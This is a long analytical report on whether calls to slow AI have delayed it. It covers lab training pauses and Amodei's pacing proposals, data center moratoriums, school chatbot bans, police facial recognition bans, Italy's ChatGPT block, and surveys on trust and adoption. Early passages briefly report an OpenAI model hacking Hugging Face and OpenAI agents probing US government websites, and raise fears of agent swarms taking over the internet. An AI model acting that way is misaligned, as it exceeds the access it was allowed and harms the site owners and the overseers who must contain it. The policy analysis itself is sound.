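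OpenAI was the first lab to pause frontier training, which it did after one of its models hacked Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported the pause in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, along with a shift of resources to safety. On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures by Stanciuc's count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the work that AI does to improve AI. Because they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, a lab could continue at full speed without contradicting the letter.

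Amodei went further in a September essay, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

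The essay proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

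Only the second and third steps would slow AI development. The first makes it possible to check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down, and it was the only one Anthropic could take alone. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The same day, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

Two weeks later OpenAI halted training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to pause again in future. These two halts are the clearest cases in 2026 of a company stopping work on its newest models, but both followed incidents,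 so it is hard to attribute them to calls to slow down. OpenAI might have stopped anyway out of embarrassment, though it may have stopped more readily because its employees and chief executive were already asking for caution.

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord because it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it set no limit on the pace of AI development.

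### The November proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in the first three weeks of November. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a five-part federal law. The first three parts would require risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, mandatory testing with the power to block a model, and embedded evaluators. The other two deal with speed. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

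That last rule resembles the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. They add that slower growth can be worthwhile even when nobody learns anything from it, because it gives people time to develop remedies.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas Anthropic's leaked October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026) is mostly critical of Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he strongly agrees with leaving states this freedom and with keeping companies liable for the harm they cause. Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

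Anthropic had meanwhile taken several steps on its own, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Some launches had slipped as a result, although the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

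OpenAI published its own essay that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. Such a limit could eventually matter more than any delay, but it doesn't slow a company whose models are still below it.

The table separates what each step promised from what it held back.

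| Step in 2026 | Status | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Request to the government | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's halts, July and September | Company's own decision | Training of its newest models |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic's commitment, which OpenAI promised to match | Nothing directly |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary agreement | Nothing directly |
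| Anthropic's release pause | Company's own decision | General release of new frontier models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Company's own decision | Start of the next generation, by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Experiment | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Proposal to Congress | Nothing until they become law |

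### Is the six-week delay real?

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the strongest candidate for a slowdown caused by a call to slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to a security incident, which is the main rival explanation for OpenAI's halts. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

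A six-week pause could also fit into a normal production schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is expensive and harder to explain as scheduling. These are guesses by outsiders. To know whether Anthropic lost six weeks, one would need its schedule from before the decision and a record of how it used its chips during the pause.

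Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors didn't seem worried about the cost of the delay. They may have liked the security work or expected the delay to make little difference.

### What 14 or 90 days would change

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, on tasks that are mostly software work. If all progress stopped for *d* days and then resumed at the old rate, the loss would be *d*/110 of a doubling.

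Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. The table applies both trends to the waits under discussion. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the legal waiting period.

| Length of a complete stop | Doublings lost | A 20-hour horizon would otherwise have reached | Epoch points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 0.13 | 22 hours | 0.5 |
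| 6 weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 0.38 | 26 hours | 1.6 |
| 60 days (proposed law, lower end) | 0.55 | 29 hours | 2.3 |
| 90 days (proposed law, upper end) | 0.82 | 35 hours | 3.5 |
| 6 months (2023 letter) | 1.67 | 63 hours | 7.0 |

So even the longest wait Amodei proposed would set progress back by less than one doubling per generation of models. The actual effect would be smaller than the table shows, because progress continues during the waiting periods. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter, explains that during the 14 days Anthropic can use its new model for safety and security work and can continue capabilities research with the old one.

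Suppose that research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken seven days with the new one, so the rule delays them by seven days. If the new model is only 25% faster, the delay is less than three days. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait delays them by 45 days in the first case and 18 in the second. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model speeds it up most, which is also when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

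Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's version almost worthless. He compares it with slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of Claude followed the start of full self-improvement, as Häggström supposes, waits of up to 14 days each would add up to at most 84 days. Amodei presents the 14 days as a first small step that Anthropic may extend.

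### The trend since the calls

Capabilities have grown faster since the calls began. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour for the best models. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen by almost half, and public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, as measured on a new and harder set of tasks.

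Epoch's index shows no slowdown either. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, five more than the previous best and above the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Constantin notes that on November 29, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

This is good evidence that no call has stopped frontier AI or slowed it dramatically, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects and almost none about the steps of autumn 2026. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's September essay, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work on it before the essay appeared. The models that Anthropic delayed from November to January don't exist yet. Any effect of that delay should appear in releases well into 2027.

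Even then, the effect may be too small to detect. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, with a 95% interval from about one hour to almost four and a half. A six-week stop would lower a time horizon by less than a quarter, which is well within that range of uncertainty. METR also warns that the newest models are harder to measure.

A more basic problem is that the trend might have changed even without the calls. Suppose AI's help with research would have cut the doubling time to 3.2 months, but caution kept it at 3.6. After six months, the best models would have a time horizon 13% shorter than they would otherwise have had, but observers would still see the fastest progress on record and could miss the slowdown. Campaigners could just as easily claim credit for a slowdown that happened because a data center opened late.

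Companies that ignored a call to slow down make a poor control group for those that heeded it, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they react to each other. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI speeds up to take its customers, the gap between them will overstate how much the whole field has slowed. If OpenAI instead sees less need to hurry and slows down too, the gap will understate it.

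Evaluators embedded in AI companies could judge the effect of delays better than outsiders who have only a trend line. They could record a company's planned training dates before it announces a delay, then check how much computing power it used and for what. With years of such records from several companies, they could tell whether delays add up to slower progress or companies make up the time later.

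### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The newest request for delay covers only cryptography research. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency responsible for codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work in this field. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* adds that the NSA wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

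A company might have been more willing to accept this request than the 2023 letter. It came from a government agency rather than campaigners, concerned a danger that both companies had already confirmed, and did not require them to give up a product. But the companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

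If the companies comply, the public may not be able to tell. The companies already withhold their methods and the names of the affected algorithms, so a year without new results could mean that they have stopped looking or have found more and kept it secret.

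## Where has public opposition delayed AI on the ground?

Opponents of AI have held up data centers, classroom chatbots and police software. They succeeded mostly with arguments about electricity bills, water, children, bias and privacy, while fear of catastrophe contributed little. Many of the delays were short or easy to get around, but some of the newest restrictions on data centers could last long enough to matter.

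### Seventy-five data centers or three

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centers, but the delays so far have come from towns, counties and states. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025, according to its *Q1 2026*. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

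In October the research firm SemiAnalysis published a seemingly opposite finding. It checked individual data center projects in areas with local moratoriums, which numbered more than 300, and expected only three to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts their combined power capacity, the usual measure of data center size, at about 2.3 gigawatts (GW). That is 11% of the roughly 21 GW planned in those areas, and equal to 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027.

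| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | Projects that a local moratorium is likely to delay |
| Time frame | January to June 2026, looking back | From October 2026, looking ahead |
| Result | 75 projects, then 45 | 3 projects |
| Size | $130 billion, then $68 billion | 2.3 GW |
| Main exclusion | Delays with other causes | The state permit freeze in Texas |

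Both counts can be right. Residents can stop a data center without a moratorium, for instance by persuading the council to refuse a zoning change or by suing until the developer gives up. Data Center Watch would count such a project, but SemiAnalysis would not.

Many moratoriums also cover places where nobody is about to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities, though it had received no proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, barred data centers through 2031 because its water supply is limited, also without a specific project in mind. These bans add to the count of moratoriums but don't delay any projects. Even when a moratorium covers a planned site, it often doesn't hold up the developer. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash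 Goes Bipartisan*, explain that most such projects already had legal protection or didn't need the affected permit until after the pause expired.

The number of bans is uncertain too. Interconnected, a newsletter with a public dashboard, counted 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 by August. Some of the difference from SemiAnalysis's 300 must be due to growth, but the two counts may also use different definitions of a moratorium.

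A "blocked or delayed" total can include both a project that waits two months for a hearing and one that its developer abandons. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that another firm, Sightline Climate, had found only nine cancellations by late February, and that most of the other troubled projects were just late. Dollar totals are also hard to convert into computing capacity. If a gigawatt of data center costs $10 billion without its chips and $40 billion with them, $130 billion could represent anywhere from about 3 to 13 GW.

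Each producer has customers who might prefer a particular answer. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells detailed reports on political risk, which are worth more if the risk is serious. A group that looks for opposition is also more likely to notice contested projects than quiet ones, which may help explain why the affected projects amounted to more than half of the large ones it began tracking in the second quarter. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities for cloud companies, chip makers and investors. The firm has a forecast of very fast growth to defend, and in June its *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) had already disputed a widely repeated pessimistic estimate. But its customers would lose money if it badly underestimated the delays, so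 it has a reason to get them right.

SemiAnalysis's number is more useful for estimating how much computing power AI companies will have in 2027. Developers have already started building about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 busiest states, and a new ban can do little to stop a half-finished building. Many of the projects that towns are refusing now would probably not have opened before 2028 anyway. Data Center Watch is a better guide to how often developers meet resistance.

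### The exception in Texas

The estimate of 2.3 GW leaves out restrictions in Texas, the largest data center market in the US. The state began an audit of requests to connect to its grid on August 3, 2026. On September 21 it also froze permits from its environmental regulator, which stopped developers from avoiding the grid by building their own power plants. Barkin and colleagues, who produced the estimate, call a long freeze the biggest single risk to their forecast.

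The US is expected to add 62.2 GW in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas, so the state's permit freeze could affect more than 18 GW. Builders haven't started on most of the national total. The delay depends on which permits each project still needs and on when Governor Greg Abbott lets the regulator issue them again. The grid operator aims to file its audit by December 10. If permits resumed around then, some projects could absorb the lost time. If the state waited for new laws to take effect in late summer 2027, the freeze would last close to a year.

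Texas officials acted because of concerns about the grid and water, not about what AI might do. Voters were pushing in the same direction. In the ten governors' races that Barkin and colleagues followed before the November elections, nine of the 20 nominees wanted to pause new construction and the other 11 wanted to attach conditions, with both parties about evenly split. Conditions are much less of a threat to the industry than a pause, because a developer can meet them by paying for a power line or changing a cooling system, but cannot get a permit while permits are paused.

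Some of the time lost to a moratorium would have been lost anyway. Axios reported in February that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late. A site that has to wait two years for a grid connection is not delayed further by a one-year moratorium during that wait. This is another reason a long list of restrictions can have little effect on computing capacity. The effect would grow if companies solved their power problems.

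Growth in the opposition may have slowed. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reported 833 opposition groups, about twice as many as at the end of 2025. In its next count, Data Center Watch found 843. It also found that one petition against a Tennessee project supplied more than a third of the second quarter's signatures, so rising signature totals don't necessarily mean that more towns are organizing.

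### New York's one-year pause

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state to stop issuing environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write rules for the industry. The rules will include a general environmental study so that companies face consistent standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

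Hochul gave local reasons for the pause. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* quotes her on the power grid, land, noise and "especially our water supply". Household bills were also a concern, and earlier in the year she had told regulators to make data centers pay more for electricity or supply their own. The head of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union replied that the pause would only kill well-paid union jobs.

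The order is narrower than the moratorium that state legislators had passed on June 4. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* records votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The legislators' bill covers data centers from 20 MW, so a developer planning a 30 MW data center can go ahead under Hochul's order but would have to wait under the bill. The order also exempts permit applications that the state had already accepted as complete. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 3 that the bill was only then on its way to the governor and that many upstate residents wanted her to sign it.

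Estimates of how much data center development New York has stopped vary widely. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the state's pipeline at $10 billion, much of it in early planning. Hochul's order cites requests to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the grid. These figures can't describe the same projects, since $10 billion would pay for only a small part of 12 GW. A request to connect is a weak sign that anyone will build, because a developer can file several for a single-site project.

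New York was also a minor data center market to begin with, partly because its commercial electricity is among the most expensive in North America. At the end of 2025, New York and New Jersey together had 657 MW of data centers operating, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. A pause in Virginia would have been much stronger evidence that public opposition can slow AI.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected other states to copy New York. Oregon has since stopped issuing some air and water permits for data centers until July 2027, and Texas has its own freeze. But neither state was necessarily copying New York, because Oregon had already restricted building on state land and the Texas freeze began with a problem on the state's grid.

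### Maine's veto, and the towns that acted anyway

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. In April 2026 its legislature passed a temporary moratorium on those above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. According to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she thought a moratorium was appropriate because of what large data centers had done to the environment and to electricity rates in other states. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay.

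The mill made up an estimated 22% of Jay's tax base when it shut in 2023. The data center was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and it would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. The governor accepted the statewide argument but gave more weight to the jobs in Jay.

Mills pointed to letters of support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*, used emails to show that a developer had solicited some of these letters to make the veto easier to defend. The letters may still have been sincere, since The Maine Monitor described town and school officials as getting what they wanted when the veto stood.

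On April 29, the Maine House voted 72 to 65 to override the governor's veto of a statewide ban, 20 short of the 92 votes required (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 828V*, 2026). The bill's original majorities of 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate were also below two-thirds. Data Center Watch wrote that Maine "came within one House vote" of a ban, which is wrong if it means a single legislator. Maine did come close to a moratorium in another sense, because the governor would have signed the bill if it had included one exemption.

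No statewide delay took effect, and Maine towns then began to impose their own. In November, voters in eight towns approved restrictions on data centers, including a permanent ban in North Berwick (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). These votes are better evidence of public feeling than of lost computing power. Dover-Foxcroft also considered a six-month ban, although a developer was unlikely to want to build there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). Two state legislators have promised a new bill (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*).

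### Where blocked projects go

If a developer loses one site and builds at another, local opposition has only delayed the new computing capacity. Suppose residents block a 1 GW project and the company opens an identical one elsewhere six months later than planned. Data Center Watch would record the whole project as disrupted, although AI companies would have lost only six months' use of it. Its headline totals don't separate relocated projects from abandoned ones, so they can't be used to work out how much capacity was permanently lost.

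In Tucson, Arizona, public opposition changed the design of a large data center, Project Blue, but did not stop the project. In August 2025 the city council unanimously rejected annexing the site after residents protested about the project's use of water in a desert. The developer kept the site, which remained under county rules, and switched to a cooling design that needs far less water.

A neighboring town can make relocation harder by acting early. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the nearby city of Superior, Wisconsin, responded in June 2026 with its own one-year moratorium. One town's refusal makes little difference to a company that can choose among thousands. Companies have fewer alternatives when a whole state stops issuing permits, especially a state with as much cheap land and power as Texas. In New York, Kate Boicourt of the Environmental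 Defense Fund wanted statewide standards because separate municipal rules could simply shift development from one place to another.

### Chatbots in school

Limits on using AI are easier to impose than limits on building, and usually easier to evade. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, weeks after its release, over worries about cheating, accuracy and students' learning. Students could still use it on their phones or at home. David Banks, who ran the school system, lifted the ban in May and blamed "knee-jerk fear" for the original decision.

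In September 2026, New York again announced a ban on students' use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and Los Angeles announced one too. They are the two largest school districts in the US. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. The argument this time is plainly about children, since New York exempted older students. Both bans were less than three months old in early December. Schools still have little control over what students do at home.

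Little research tests whether the districts are right. In November 2026 a Stanford review found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, out of 1,686 papers on AI and learning. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A precautionary ban is easier to defend when the benefits are this uncertain, but a complete ban also removes the use that seems more promising and leaves students to experiment at home, where chatbots will readily do the work for them. The delay will be more useful if the districts compare students' results with and without AI.

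### Police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. More than a dozen others followed, including Boston, Portland and New Orleans. Supporters of the bans argued that the technology was racially biased and enabled mass surveillance.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial-analysis programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The programs classified people's sex and didn't identify individuals, so the study didn't directly measure how often police software would pick out the wrong suspect. But in January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after a false facial recognition match.

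Several of the restrictions did not last:

- New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising and the police short of officers, its council voted to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. The full ban had lasted 19 months.
- Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission from July 2021, which amounted to a ban. A new law let them use the technology again a year later.
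- California barred police from running facial recognition on body camera footage for three years from January 2020, and legislators let the ban expire.

Fear of crime was the main reason New Orleans ended its ban on facial recognition, but the argument that the software was biased also had a weakness. It implies that the police may use the software once it works equally well on everyone, and developers did make it more accurate. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken the objection to surveillance, because software that recognizes everyone correctly is better for tracking people.

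Police also got around the bans while they were in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match, and that officers in Austin, Texas, had made at least 13 such requests. In New Orleans, police went beyond the relaxed rules, which allowed searches for particular suspects but not continuous scanning. The Post found in 2025 that they had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people.

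The bans may have hindered the police less than either side expected. Politico found that police completed 15 search requests in the first year after New Orleans lifted its ban. Nine produced no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. This is a tiny sample from one city, but it gives little reason to think the earlier ban let many violent criminals escape.

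### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Italy was the first Western country to act against ChatGPT in this way. The regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. Ten days before the order, a leak had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked visitors in Italy in response to the order.

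The authority set conditions for lifting the restriction, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. OpenAI published clearer information, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and began asking Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks. Compared with the other cases, this delay was effective because the regulator used a short interruption to get specific changes. It was less effective at protecting children, who could lie about their age.

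Italians found ways around the block almost immediately. Some used virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country, and one programmer launched a substitute called PizzaGPT that ran on OpenAI's technology.

In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how the interruption affected programmers. They compared the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and traffic data showed a jump in the use of tools for avoiding censorship over the same period. This suggests that programmers found a workaround after two days.

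Kreitmeir and Raschky later analyzed more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT that experts knew how to use or ignore. Output on GitHub is also only part of a programmer's work, and a few days are too short to show whether people learn more without a chatbot. The larger study is a reason not to cite the 50% fall as the loss of output caused by banning ChatGPT, but the evidence that Italians quickly got around the ban still stands.

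## Can caution speed a technology up?

Safeguards such as the age check that OpenAI added in Italy can delay a product at first, but they may persuade more people to use it later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, argues that misuse, malfunctions and disruption "can erode trust and impede adoption", so the risks have to be managed if AI is to reach its full potential.

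Caution might also speed up AI development by accident. People who hear that AI could end the world may conclude that it is powerful enough to be worth building before anyone else does.

### Confidence in safeguards and acceptance of AI

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers in a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly each belief is linked to trust and acceptance after allowing for the other beliefs. The link between trust and acceptance was 0.43, where zero means no link. The last column of the table adds each belief's direct link with acceptance to its indirect link through trust. For safeguards, the total is 0.17 + 0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.44.

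| Belief or background | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are adequate, and institutions will use AI well | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| AI brings benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AI is risky | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

If these links are causal, a government that wants people to accept AI would gain much more by convincing them that the safeguards work than by playing down the risks.

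There are good reasons to doubt that the estimated effects of safeguards on trust are fully causal. The safeguards measure includes confidence that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest, which is very close to trust in AI itself. This overlap would help explain why the model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, an unusually high figure for an opinion survey. People who already like AI may also assume that the rules are adequate. Most respondents didn't know of any laws or policies that applied to AI, so their opinion of the safeguards can't have depended much on what the laws contained.

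Familiarity with AI may also build trust in it, rather than trust leading people to use it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews earlier surveys in which people with more experience or knowledge of AI were generally more willing to use and support it, except in autonomous weapons. Comparing countries doesn't settle whether trust increases use either. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) places India and Nigeria at the top for both trust in AI and use at work, and Germany and Slovakia low on both. Younger or more urban samples in the emerging economies could produce that pattern even if trust had no effect on use.

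### Use has grown while trust has fallen

Gillespie's team had asked similar questions in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Two years later, the share of employees who said their organization used AI had risen from 34% to 71%, and the share who used it themselves from 54% to 67%. Over the same period, trust fell in most of those countries, and views on whether AI laws were adequate did not change overall. Rising trust therefore can't explain the growth in use. American polls have also found growing use alongside low trust.

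The workplace results also offer little evidence that safeguards increase use. Knowledge of AI was the best predictor of how often employees used it (0.46), followed by an employer's encouragement and training (0.23). Trust was a very weak predictor (0.05), and employees used AI slightly less often where employers had more rules for responsible AI (−0.09). Employers with sensitive data may both write more rules and have fewer tasks suitable for a chatbot, so the rules may not have reduced use.

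Defenders of the trust argument can reply that use would have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more. Trust should also matter more in uses where people can't check the answer and a mistake could injure them than it does for chatbots.

### Certificates, labels and the prospect of rules

Experiments on medical AI have tested this more directly. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two visits whose features the researchers varied at random.

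| Feature of the visit | Change in probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | +32 points |
| A clinician is present | +18 points |
| AI was trained on representative data, rather than no information about the data | +12 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | +11 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | +11 points |
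| Certification by the local hospital | +8 points |

Official approval clearly helped, but performance helped more. Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so it can't show whether FDA approval would persuade someone who wanted to see a doctor without AI.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences among 340 American patients who read labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight or the benefit over usual care each made patients 13% to 18% more likely to accept the device. Details of how the maker would handle malfunctions had less influence. Patients may prefer a regulator's verdict to an explanation of the safety work behind it, which would tempt companies to spend as little as possible on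 getting approval.

A certificate also has to raise use by enough to make up for the time it takes. Suppose that 50% of patients would accept an uncertified tool and 61% a certified one, and that certification takes six months. After *T* months, the certified tool has had more use in total if

0.61 × (*T* − 6) > 0.50 × *T*

which is true after about 33 months. A two-year certification process would take 11 years to pay off in this way. The 11-point gain is borrowed from choices between two AI visits, so it is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out any injuries that the testing prevents.

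Better information about AI systems can improve people's choices among them without making people use AI more. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided more of the poor ones but did not use AI more often. Another group also saw the quality of each system's data and could identify the good systems, which were right 90% of the time. That group still handed over only about 58% of the decisions, and did around 20% worse than if they had always used a good system.

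The prospect of regulation can even discourage companies from adopting AI. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly showed different proposed AI rules to more than a thousand American managers. Information about the rules made managers take safety, privacy and bias more seriously but reduced their intention to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training employees and buying software. The experiment predates ChatGPT and measured intentions rather than purchases, but it is the best direct evidence against the claim that regulation speeds adoption.

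These results are compatible. A patient who sees an approved product is reassured and has no paperwork to do, while a manager who reads about a proposed rule expects costs and has no approved product to buy yet. Rules might therefore slow adoption while companies wait for them, then help it once products are approved. A German trial, registered as *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)*, is due to test whether clear workplace policies make employees use AI more, but it isn't scheduled to end until May 2027.

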